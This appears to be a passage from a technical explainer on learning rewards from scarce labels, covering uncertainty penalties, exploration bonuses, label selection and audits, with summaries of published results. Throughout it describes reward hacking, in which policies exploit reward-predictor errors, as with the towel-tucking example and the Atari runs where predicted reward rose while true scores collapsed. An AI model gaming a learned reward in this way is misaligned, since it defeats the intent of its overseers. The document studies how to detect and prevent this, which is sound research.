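3. The penalty lowers the best policy's return by at most twice its uncertainty, so Ṽ(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2U(π*).

Together, these give

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2U(π*) + ε.

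The bound on the loss depends on the predictor's uncertainty only along the best policy's path. If the best policy never flings towels, even high uncertainty about flinging them adds nothing to the bound.

Without the penalty, the predicted return can overrate the learned policy by U(π̂) and underrate the best one by U(π*). The same three steps then give

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ U(π*) + U(π̂) + ε.

The extra term U(π̂) covers the predictor's errors on whatever behavior the policy learns, and training favors behavior that the predictor overrates. If the best policy has a total uncertainty of 0.5 points and some other behavior has 5, the bound is 1 point with the penalty and 5.5 without it, plus ε in both cases.

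The comparison reverses if the best policy is the uncertain one. In the example of A and B with k = 1, B's true reward could be as high as 1.2 while A's is 0.65, so choosing A could lose 0.55. Choosing B could lose at most 0.15, if A earns 0.75 and B earns 0.6. Pessimism therefore gives a useful guarantee only when the labels cover good behavior well.

The assumption also has to hold for every prediction at once. With normal errors and k = 2, a penalized reward is higher than the true reward about 2.3 percent of the time. About 230 of 10,000 attempts would therefore be scored too high, and training would favor them.

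### Provable Data Sharing

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to recordings with only some rewards. For a linear predictor, their method, *Provable Data Sharing*, gives each step the reward

r̃(s, a) = max{φᵀθ̂ − α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0}, where Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + νI.

Here φ is the step's feature vector, θ̂ contains the weights fitted by ridge regression with penalty ν, and the sum runs over the labeled steps. The square root is the same uncertainty a Bayesian linear head calculates. True rewards are never negative in this setting, so raising a negative bound to zero keeps it valid.

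If rewards and state changes are both linear in d known features, the learned policy's loss is, with high probability, at most

(2c·r_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(d³ζ₁ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + (4·r_max / (1 − γ)) × √(d²ζ₂ / (N₀C₀)).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled steps, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy's behavior. r_max is the largest possible reward, c is a constant, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. The first term is the learning algorithm's error, which unlabeled steps reduce because they show what follows each action. The second term is the reward uncertainty. Only labels reduce it, and halving it takes about four times as many.

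The theorem's constants are too large when few steps are labeled. Suppose there are five features, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 80 labeled steps cover all five directions equally. For a confidence parameter of 0.1, the theorem sets α to about 13.4, so the penalty is about 3.3 for a step whose feature vector has length 1. That exceeds the largest possible reward, so every such step gets a reward of zero. Even with this ideal coverage, bringing the penalty below 1 would take about 1,200 labeled steps. When labels are this scarce, the method reduces to filling in missing rewards with zeros, as Hu and colleagues point out.

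For neural networks, Hu and colleagues trained ten predictors, took the lowest of their scores and subtracted k times their standard deviation. They set k automatically to

25 × max(labeled mean − unlabeled mean, 0) / |labeled mean|,

where both means are of predicted rewards. If labeled steps average 0.5 and unlabeled ones 0.4, k is 5. But if the predictor badly overrates the unlabeled steps, their mean can exceed the labeled one. The formula then sets k to zero and leaves only the caution of taking the lowest score, just when more is needed.

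The table shows some of their results on two simulated walking robots, with 50,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled steps. Scores use a standard scale and are averaged over five runs.

| Robot | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Zeros | Plain prediction | Penalized prediction | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium policy | medium policy | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | expert | random policy | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
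| Hopper | random policy | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | medium policy | medium policy | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker | expert | random policy | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | random policy | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

The penalty beat plain prediction in nine of the ten settings on these robots, and it also beat filling in zeros in nine of the ten. It was less consistent in a simulated maze, where filling in zeros and keeping only the unlabeled steps with high estimated values did better in two of four settings.

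### When more labels do not help

The standard method for learning rewards from comparisons is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the rewards that make the expert's choices most probable. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) constructed a problem with one decision and four actions, and proved that a policy trained on these rewards has an average loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

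A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose dragging the towel is worth 1 point, while dropping it and flinging it are both worth 0. The expert compares a drag with a drop n − 1 times, and a fling with a drop only once. Flings and drops are equally good, so the fling has a 50% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives flinging the highest reward allowed, and the robot flings. The average loss is about half a point whether n is 100 or a million, because the extra comparisons never involve a fling. A pessimistic learner keeps a large penalty on flinging and learns to drag.

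This works because the labels cover dragging, the best behavior. If flinging were best, the pessimistic learner would probably miss it. Zhu and colleagues made this coverage condition part of their bound. For linear rewards, and ignoring the ridge penalty, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where δ is the chance that the bound fails, φ* is the best policy's average feature vector, and Σ is the average of uuᵀ over the comparisons, with u the difference between the two options' features. The second factor is small when the comparisons cover the best policy well. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

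The reference vector v keeps the penalty from counting uncertainty that the options share, such as the unknown effect of being airborne when every option is airborne. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

The theory doesn't fully apply to neural networks. When the reward is nonlinear in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the predictor's error doesn't shrink to zero as the number of labels grows. They suggest KL penalties and cautious offline algorithms as practical substitutes for the exact penalty.

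### Pessimistic best-of-n

Liu, Lu and Sun (December 2025) applied the lower bound to best-of-n sampling in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They fitted a linear head with 2,048 features to comparisons from about 1,500 people and estimated how reliably different kinds of people chose the better answer. Their method picks the answer with the highest lower bound instead of the one with the highest predicted reward. They proved that its loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, and depends on how well the data cover the best answers.

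They tested this on 805 prompts, with a separate reward model as the gold model.

| Candidates per prompt | Gold score, highest prediction | Gold score, highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, including those with three other variants of best-of-n, though the margins were small and the results have no error bars. The penalty did little to prevent overoptimization, since going from 40 to 128 candidates lowered the score by about 50 points with or without it.

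One possible reason is that the uncertainty hardly varied. If every candidate has the same uncertainty, subtracting it leaves their order unchanged. Liu and colleagues give 95 percent intervals for the difference in reward between answers in two example comparisons. The predicted differences were 0.02 and 1.55, but both intervals extended about 1.16 points either side. Two examples are too few to establish that the uncertainty was nearly constant, but anyone using a penalty can check how much it varies among the candidates.

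### Penalizing the direction of an update

Policy-gradient methods that compare scores within a group of responses make a response more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) proposed measuring how easily a small change in the predictor would turn an increase in a response's likelihood into a decrease, or the reverse.

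Let Aⱼ be the difference between response j's score and the group average, hⱼ its feature vector, and h̄ the group's average feature vector. For a linear head, the smallest change in the weights that could bring Aⱼ to zero has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

The method multiplies Aⱼ by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of change to guard against. Suppose two responses both score 1 point above average, and their features are 2 and 10 units from the group's average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first response keeps 60 percent of its weight, while the second gets a weight of −1, so training discourages it.

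This differs from a lower confidence bound in two ways. It is symmetric, so it discourages low-scoring responses with unusual features less, or even encourages them. It also doesn't account for where the labels are, since Δ depends only on the current responses and the head. It therefore guarantees that the direction holds under small changes in the head, but not that the direction is right.

Ono and colleagues compared several kinds of caution by measuring how often a gold model rated the policy's output above a human-written reference. The table shows these percentages for their smaller models.

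| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Assistant replies, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Trained without extra caution | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| Pessimistic reward based on the labels (AdvPO) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| Penalty on unsupported outputs | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| Sign robustness | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

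Sign robustness did best in five of six settings, including three with larger models. AdvPO, an earlier method, is the closest one here to the penalty in the theorems. It beat training without extra caution in five of six settings. The ensemble penalty made all four summarization results worse, but the ensemble was built from smaller models to keep its total size comparable.

Ono and colleagues used the gold model's scores to choose every method's settings, which a learner with few true rewards could not do. Their method still needed a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed when that penalty was very weak. The method helped most when the predictor had the fewest labels, which was still 116,000 comparisons.

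### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The derivation fails at its first step if the penalized reward can exceed the true reward. Let X(π̂) be the average total of this excess over the learned policy's episodes. The bound becomes

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2U(π*) + ε + X(π̂),

so the loss again depends on wherever training takes the policy. For example, when all five predictors score the towel with the tucked edge at 8, the penalized reward is 8 for any multiplier. If the true reward is 3, X is 5 for a policy that always hides the edge.

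The multiplier can also be hard to set when the uncertainty is not zero. In the smoothing example, the Bayesian linear head predicted 0.73 points per stroke with a standard deviation of 0.26. If the multiplier k is below 2.84, the penalized reward rises with every stroke. If k is above 2.84, the penalized reward is negative for any number of strokes, so with a floor at zero every attempt gets a reward of zero. No multiplier makes the robot stop at two or three strokes, because the linear formula is wrong.

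*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends Provable Data Sharing to kernel predictors, which can fit curves. The Gaussian process with a prior mean of 10 would still need a k of about 8 to rank six strokes below two.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* raises two related objections: uncertainty estimates may not generalize to outputs unlike the training data, and general penalties lower the value of behavior the predictor scores accurately. Its method gives the lowest possible value to any action that the labeled data do not support and leaves other values alone. This avoids choosing a multiplier, but the learner still has to decide which actions count as supported. In the paper's tests, the predictor agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons involving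 supported responses, but only 58.1 percent of those involving unsupported ones. In Ono and colleagues' tests, the method did best in one setting and worse than training without extra caution in two.

### Whether the penalty duplicates other caution

Offline algorithms already assign low values to actions with little data, so a reward penalty largely counts the same uncertainty twice when every recording has a label, but the penalty and the low values address different uncertainties when few recordings do. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 flings, 10 of them labeled. Uncertainty about an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so uncertainty about what happens after a fling falls to about 3 percent of its starting value, while uncertainty about its reward falls only to about 32 percent. An offline algorithm that treats predicted rewards as real ones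 cannot account for this uncertainty about the reward.

Hu and colleagues' results support using both, but they are hard to interpret. Training with the penalty scored higher than training on the true rewards in nine of ten settings on the walking robots and tied in the other, so the penalty must do more than correct errors in the rewards. It may add caution that their offline algorithm lacked, or it may favor behavior near the labeled data. Subtracting the same penalty from the true rewards would help separate the effect of caution from that of reward errors.

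Results also depend on the algorithm and data. When a random policy produced the labeled steps and an expert produced the unlabeled ones, assigning zero reward to the unlabeled steps scored 4.3 on the hopper task in Hu and colleagues' test but 95.9 in Yu and colleagues'. The two tests used different offline algorithms, and Yu and colleagues had ten times as many expert steps.

### Staying with labeled behavior

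A larger multiplier k makes the assumption behind the guarantee more likely to hold, but it weakens the guarantee, because the bound 2U(π*) grows in proportion to k. As k increases, differences in uncertainty eventually outweigh any difference in predicted reward.

Suppose drags have a predicted reward of 4 with an uncertainty of 0.1, flings have 8 with an uncertainty of 2, and both predictions are correct. Once k exceeds about 2.1, the robot drags every towel and earns 4 points less each time than it would by flinging. If it learns only from old recordings, that may be a reasonable sacrifice to avoid something worse. If it can make new attempts and have them scored, the penalty also prevents it from learning more about flings. The expert has no new flings to score, so the robot's uncertainty about them stays at 2.

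## When should a policy seek out uncertain rewards?

If the expert will score new attempts, the robot can favor behavior whose reward is uncertain instead of penalizing it. The expert's score then reveals either a better behavior or an error in the predictor. Researchers call this strategy *optimism*. It helps only if the expert scores the trial, because an unscored trial takes just as much work to run but gives the predictor no new information about reward.

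### Three ways to favor uncertainty

The most direct method is to train on an *upper confidence bound*, r̂ + kσ. In the previous section's example, behavior A had a predicted reward of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and B had 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With k = 1, the upper bounds are 0.75 and 1.2, so the robot tries B. Each label reduces B's uncertainty, and the robot returns to A only when B's upper bound falls below A's.

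Optimism has an advantage over pessimism because an optimistic learner tries whatever it overrates, so labels expose the error and it can be corrected. A pessimistic learner's underestimates go uncorrected because it never tests them.

In *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, the learner draws one reward function at random from its posterior at the start of each episode and acts as if that function were true. If the posteriors for A and B are normal and independent, B's draw is higher about 74 percent of the time. With an ensemble, the learner can pick one member at random. Of the five predictors that scored drags at about 5 and flings at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, three score flinging higher, so the robot would fling in 60 percent of episodes. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to an ensemble of language models, one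 of which writes both responses that a person compares.

A *disagreement bonus* adds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to its mean score. This is the same formula as the upper bound, but the multiplier is usually small and shrinks during training, so the result is not meant to be a valid bound.

### The cost when few trials get a label

Suppose B is really worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.7. If the expert scores every attempt exactly, the robot loses 0.2 units of reward by trying B once, and that one score reveals the mistake. If she scores a random 1 percent of attempts, the robot needs an average of 100 tries of B to get its first label, and it loses 100 × 0.2 = 20 units. About 5 percent of the time, it needs more than 300 tries.

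Label noise multiplies this loss. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the labels for B average 0.5, a Bayesian predictor's upper bound for B is 0.91 after one label, 0.81 after two and 0.75 after three. It falls below A's only after the fourth label, when it reaches 0.71. Getting four labels takes 400 attempts on average and loses 80 units.

Thompson sampling tries B less often than the upper bound does, but it has the same problem because each label for B still takes 100 tries. Letting the robot request a label for its first attempt at B works better. With exact labels, this saves an average of 99 tries, or 19.8 units, so it is worthwhile if a label costs less than that.

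Optimism can still increase total reward over a long run. If B were really worth 0.9, choosing it over A for 10,000 attempts would gain 2,000 units. If trying B would lose 20 units when B is bad, a chance of about 1 percent that B is good would be enough to justify trying it. But with 1 percent of attempts labeled, 10,000 attempts provide only 100 labels. If the robot has 1,000 uncertain behaviors to test and a label for one gives little information about the others, it could use up all its attempts before finding a good one.

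### When the reward stays hidden

If an agent can never observe a behavior's reward, its upper bound on that reward never comes down. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a corridor with a small coin near its starting point and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button. It never sees a reward that would correct its estimate, so it repeats this in every episode.

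The opposite failure occurs when a predictor fills in the missing rewards. In a set of small grid worlds, Parisi and colleagues hid each nonzero reward with a probability of 50 percent and replaced it with a learned estimate. Agents that started with optimistic values then learned worse policies. The estimates started near zero, so an unlabeled visit to the large coin could lower its apparent value even though the agent had seen no evidence that the reward was poor.

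One solution is to separate exploration from reward. The agent keeps a second policy used only to reach the combination of state and action it has tried least. In experiments, the agent found the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs per setting, including settings where it had to take a sequence of penalized actions to see a reward. The method counts visits to each state, so it does not directly extend to robots with continuous positions and camera images.

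In a 2025 follow-up, Kazemipour and colleagues count only the visits on which the agent saw the reward. Their bonus for an uncertain reward is β/√N, where N is that count and β sets the size of the bonus. After 400 attempts and 4 labels, the bonus is β/2, whereas counting every attempt would have cut it to β/20. If the agent has never seen a reward, the method assumes it has the lowest possible value. This assumption alone would discourage the agent from checking rewards that are merely hard to observe, so the method alternates between exploring with the bonus and seeking out unseen rewards. The method learned faster than Parisi and colleagues' on about four dozen benchmarks, all with small numbers of states.

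### A disagreement bonus for robot arms

RUNE, a method from Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, is a test of optimism with neural network predictors. A simulated robot arm learned from comparisons of short clips, and three predictors supplied the reward. At training step t, the policy received

mean score + β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ × standard deviation of the scores,

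with β₀ = 0.05 and a decay rate ρ between 0.00001 and 0.001. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so the bonus was always less than 0.06 per step. At the fastest decay it halved about every 700 steps, and at the slowest about every 70,000.

The table gives average success rates over five runs. Its last column shows the effect of doubling the number of comparisons instead of adding the bonus.

| Task | Comparisons | No bonus | Bonus | No bonus, twice the comparisons |
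|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close door | 500 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Close window | 500 | 86% | 99% | 94% |
| Open door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlock door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% | 66% |
| Open drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Sweep into hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Press button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% | 46% |

In all seven tasks, adding the bonus worked at least as well as doubling the number of comparisons. However, the standard deviation of success rates across runs was as high as 45 points, so a single failed run could explain some of the differences. For example, the door-closing results without the bonus match what four successful runs and one failure would produce.

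Several conditions favored optimism. The learner asked for comparisons on which its predictors disagreed, so uncertain behavior was likely to get a label. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The bonus also faded on a fixed schedule, which limits how much extra reward the policy gets for visiting uncertain states after labels run out.

Liang and colleagues also tried three bonuses that depend on how unfamiliar a state is, not on the reward predictors. All three sped up learning, but RUNE was faster on every task in that comparison. A state can be unfamiliar even when its reward is not in doubt, so such a bonus can lead the robot to explore where labels would add little.

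### Thompson sampling for language models

In language models, trying an uncertain response can be cheap because a rater can score it without anyone else using it. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested four ways to choose pairs of responses for comparison. For each prompt, a small model called Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidates, and the learner selected two:

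- *Passive* selection took two at random.
- *Boltzmann* selection favored candidates with high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty.
- *Infomax* chose the pair whose predicted winner the ensemble disagreed on most.
- *Double Thompson sampling* took the favorite of one randomly drawn ensemble member, then drew members again until one favored a different candidate.

The last two used an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human raters. It was designed to be inconsistent and gave the same answer twice only about 62 percent of the time.

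Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress by having each learner pick the best of 100 responses to new prompts and calculating how often the simulated raters would prefer its choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the result that passive selection reached with 30,000. Boltzmann selection was the best method that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but it also fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

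Infomax did very well early on and then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons to refine the scores of responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Thompson sampling tends to ignore such responses because few plausible reward functions rank them first.

For one prompt, the simulated raters preferred the first of two responses 57.5 percent of the time. Both double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann selection predicted the wrong winner at some point in training. The ensemble's interval still included the possibility that the first response was better, so double Thompson sampling kept testing it and eventually corrected the mistake. Boltzmann selection still preferred the wrong response after 40,000 comparisons.

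Every selected pair in this experiment got a comparison, so the experiment avoids the problem of sparse labels. A bad choice wasted one label, whereas the towel robot would make about 100 bad attempts to get one label.

### Bonuses that reward label noise

An exploration bonus should measure only epistemic uncertainty. If it also responds to label noise, the policy may seek out behavior simply because the expert scores it inconsistently. Parisi and colleagues list sensitivity to noise as a known weakness of exploration bonuses.

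Suppose dragging always scores 5, while folding the towel over a chair scores 4.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. A bonus equal to the standard deviation of the labels raises the chair to 5.5 and leaves dragging at 5. The robot will use the chair forever, because more labels don't make the expert more consistent. A bonus equal to the standard error of the average shrinks to 0.1 after 100 labels, so the chair gets 4.6 and the robot goes back to dragging.

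Using prediction error as the bonus causes the same problem. Even the best possible prediction for the chair, 4.5, will typically be off by about a point on each new label. Disagreement within an ensemble is safer if the members learn the average label. If each member memorizes different noisy labels, they may keep disagreeing for no useful reason. RUNE's labels were noise-free, so its experiments could not reveal this problem. Dwaracherla and colleagues used noisy labels, which could have revealed it, and double Thompson sampling still did best.

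### Labels on the way to high-value states

When the recordings are fixed, a learner can investigate uncertain rewards without taking new actions, by having an expert score recorded steps. This requires only the expert's time. Zhang and colleagues designed their labeling method, SURE (Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction), for this setting.

Under the bound described earlier, the most valuable label is the one that most reduces the predictor's uncertainty along the best policy's path. If each state and action has a separate feature and the ridge penalty is 1, the squared uncertainty after n labels is 1/(n + 1). The first label lowers it from 1 to 1/2, but the tenth only from 1/10 to 1/11. The label's value is this reduction multiplied by how often the best policy visits that state and action.

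SURE has to estimate which steps the best policy is likely to visit. Each round has four stages:

1. Fit a linear predictor to the labels so far, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and train a policy offline on the resulting rewards.
2. Take the recorded steps with the highest estimated values as temporary targets.
3. Calculate how strongly each unlabeled step leads toward those targets under the current policy. This uses *successor features*, the discounted total of the features that the policy is expected to encounter from that step onward.
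4. Request labels for the steps with the highest scores, where the score is ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²).

Here σ is the predictor's uncertainty and ρ measures reachability. A step with ρ = 0.02 and σ² = 1 scores 0.01 because it is uncertain but leads nowhere useful. A step with ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01 scores 0.005 because its reward is already well known. A step with ρ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.5 gets the label because it has the highest score of the three, 0.067.

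The current value estimates may be wrong, so 10 percent of ρ is based on how often each kind of step appears in the recordings. This helps avoid ignoring a good region that the penalized predictor still rates poorly, but it helps little with rare behavior such as flings.

The table shows what percentage of distinct recorded states each method had to label to reach 95 percent of the return achieved with every reward labeled. "Policy comparison" adapts an earlier method that requests the labels most useful for deciding which of several promising policies is best.

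| Task | SURE | Policy comparison | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71% | 6.18% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In a fourth task, with two rooms joined by a doorway, SURE needed 3.17 percent. The results are averages over 50 trials.

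Choosing what to label by uncertainty alone was barely better than random labeling in the large maze. Many uncertain states there are far from any good route, so their rewards don't affect the policy. Reachability did better in both mazes but worse on the half-cheetah, where the relevant behavior is harder to identify from rough value estimates. It can also concentrate labels around routes the predictor has already learned. Maps of one maze showed that reachability identified the useful states when the existing labels were well spread, while uncertainty did so when they were clustered.

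The advantage depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach 80 percent of the fully labeled return on the half-cheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30 percent of states and random selection needed 0.36 percent. In the large maze, SURE needed 0.06 percent and random selection needed 2.38 percent.

The label budgets are also larger than the percentages make them look. The large maze has about 4 million recorded steps, so if nearly all the states are distinct, 0.15 percent is about 6,000 labels. By the same calculation, the half-cheetah needed about 1,400 and the two rooms about 475. Each label is the exact reward for one step, and an expert who scores whole episodes cannot easily provide that.

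The results held up with two other offline algorithms, where SURE reached 90 percent of the fully labeled return with 4.4 to 13.7 times fewer labels than random selection. However, SURE requires retraining the policy after every batch of 64 labels. In the large maze, it reached 90 percent with about 30 times fewer labels than random selection but used about 20 times as much computing. The extra computing is worthwhile when labels come from an expert, but not if they are nearly free.

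Zhang and colleagues' proof allows for noisy labels, but their experiments used exact rewards from the simulator. SURE's uncertainty depends on which steps have labels, not on the labels' values, so it would not lead a policy toward steps just because their rewards are noisy, as a prediction-error bonus does. For the same reason, SURE would not identify which rewards need repeated labels.

### Optimism for labels, pessimism for the final policy

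These results support using optimism to decide what to try and label, and pessimism to choose the robot's final policy. In the example of A and B, a purely pessimistic learner with k = 1 picks A, whose lower bound is 0.65. An optimistic learner tests B first. If four labels with the same noise as before average 0.9, B's lower bound rises to 0.77 and the final policy uses B. If they average 0.5, B's lower bound falls to 0.45 and the final policy uses A.

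Each experiment tested only part of this rule. RUNE and double Thompson sampling gathered labels optimistically, but neither penalized uncertainty in the final policy. SURE did, but it used fixed recordings, so it ran no risk of a bad trial. Kazemipour and colleagues combined optimism about rewards the agent could observe with pessimism about those it could not, but only in small artificial worlds. None of these experiments tested a robot that makes new attempts, gets about 100 noisy episode scores from a person, and uses a neural network to predict the rest.

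The rule also depends on the uncertainty estimate at both stages. An error that all the predictors share, as with the tucked edge, won't prompt a request for a label or lower the score for the final policy. Optimism assumes that the robot's mistakes will do little harm. If flinging might tear the towel or injure someone, it may be better to have the expert score existing recordings of flings before the robot makes any new ones.

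## How can fresh labels detect and correct exploitation?

If every predictor in an ensemble overrates the same behavior, the predictors agree, so a penalty on uncertainty won't lower that behavior's predicted score. The expert can still expose the error through an *audit*, in which she scores a random sample of the current policy's episodes and the learner compares her scores with the predictions.

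Audits fit into training as a loop:

1. Train the policy on predicted rewards for a limited number of updates.
2. Record new episodes with the updated policy and pick some at random.
3. Have the expert score them without seeing the predictions.
4. Average the differences between predicted and true return.
5. If the predictor overrates the policy by too much, go back to an earlier policy.
6. Add the new labels to the old ones, refit the predictor, and continue.

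Recording more episodes without labels can't replace fresh labels. Averaging over more episodes reduces noise but does not remove a systematic bias in the reward (*On Training in Imagination*, 2026). If the predictor overrates every episode by half a point, the average score over 10,000 episodes is also half a point too high.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the differences between predicted and true return have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With n labels, the standard error of the average difference is 0.3/√n, which is 0.05 for 36 labels. An average overestimate of 0.1 is then two standard errors from zero.

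A learner that raises an alarm when the measured overestimate reaches two standard errors would still miss a real overestimate of 0.1 about half the time, because chance pushes the measured value below the threshold as often as above it. Catching an overestimate of that size 90 percent of the time takes about 97 labels. A predictor with no average error also triggers a false alarm in about 2.3 percent of audits, so the chance of at least one in 20 audits is 37 percent.

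The 0.3 points must already include the expert's own inconsistency. If label noise with a standard deviation of one point is added, the number of labels needed rises from 36 to 436. *On Training in Imagination* analyzes whether to buy many cheap, noisy reward labels or fewer careful ones. If some noise remains at any price, its error bound favors the cheapest labels. That result assumes the labels are right on average. If cheap labels come from a quick look through one camera that misses every hidden crease, the resulting error does not average out.

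The sample has to be random because high scores are partly luck. Suppose true returns have a standard deviation of 1 point and the predictor's errors are independent of them, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the expert scores only the top-rated 1 percent of attempts, she will find that the predictor overrated them by about 0.23 points on average, even though its errors average zero across all attempts. Labels chosen for other reasons, such as high uncertainty, are useful for refitting but should not count toward the estimate of average error.

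The sample also has to be recent, because exploitation makes the exploited behavior more common, so repeated audits become more likely to find it. In the earlier example, the robot initially tucked a crumpled edge under the towel in 0.1 percent of attempts, the predictor overrated each tuck by 5 points, and every round of training doubled the odds of a tuck. If the expert scores 120 attempts by the original policy, she has an 11 percent chance of seeing a tuck. If she instead scores 20 attempts after each of the first six rounds, the chance is 92 percent. By the sixth round, tucks make up 6 percent of attempts and have lowered the average true return by only 0.18 points.

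### Frozen and updated predictors in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether fresh labels prevent exploitation. They trained policies on nine games, starting from human demonstrations and using comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 spread over training. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons. They drew the clips at random from the current policy's recent episodes. Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement had brought no improvement and slowed the refitting.

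For the frozen condition, Ibarz and colleagues took the predictor from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This should have been easier, because the predictor was fully trained from the start. But the new policy did not do significantly better on any game than the policies trained with an updating predictor. It did much worse on *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. They reported no such collapse on *BeamRider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Pong*, *Qbert* or *Seaquest*.

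In the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, the predictor that failed was fitted only to labels from the start of training. The frozen predictors here were fitted to labels from a whole successful run, so a narrow set of clips is less likely to explain their failure. Those labels came from a different policy's behavior, and the new policy exploited errors that the old one had not found.

Even with updated predictors, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen predictors. Fresh labels can correct the predictor only toward what the labeler rewards, which can cause another kind of failure. When people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, useless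 behavior.

### Refitting over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) conducted the most systematic study of repeated refitting, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the source of true reward, 70-million-parameter predictors, and a 410-million-parameter language model as the policy. In each of four rounds, they had the current policy answer 1,000 prompts, used the gold model to compare the answers, fitted a new predictor, and used it to train the policy.

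In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at divergences that large for every way of combining the labels, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Fitting the predictor to all the labels collected so far worked best. Part of the advantage comes from having more labels, since the fourth predictor had 4,000 comparisons and the first only 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues kept the training set at its original size, labels drawn evenly from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. An audit needs recent labels, but there is no reason to discard the old ones when refitting.

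Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better predictor did not fix this, partly because the policy's answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. This is a reason to return to an earlier policy after a failed audit, as in step 5.

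Refitting can also introduce new errors. Wolf and colleagues note that existing convergence proofs for repeated refitting assume that a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the behavior it is next fitted to. Policy training can violate this assumption. If drags score 5.0 and flings 5.1, lowering the score for flings by 0.2 can turn a policy that always flings into one that always drags. The predictor may have few recent labels for drags.

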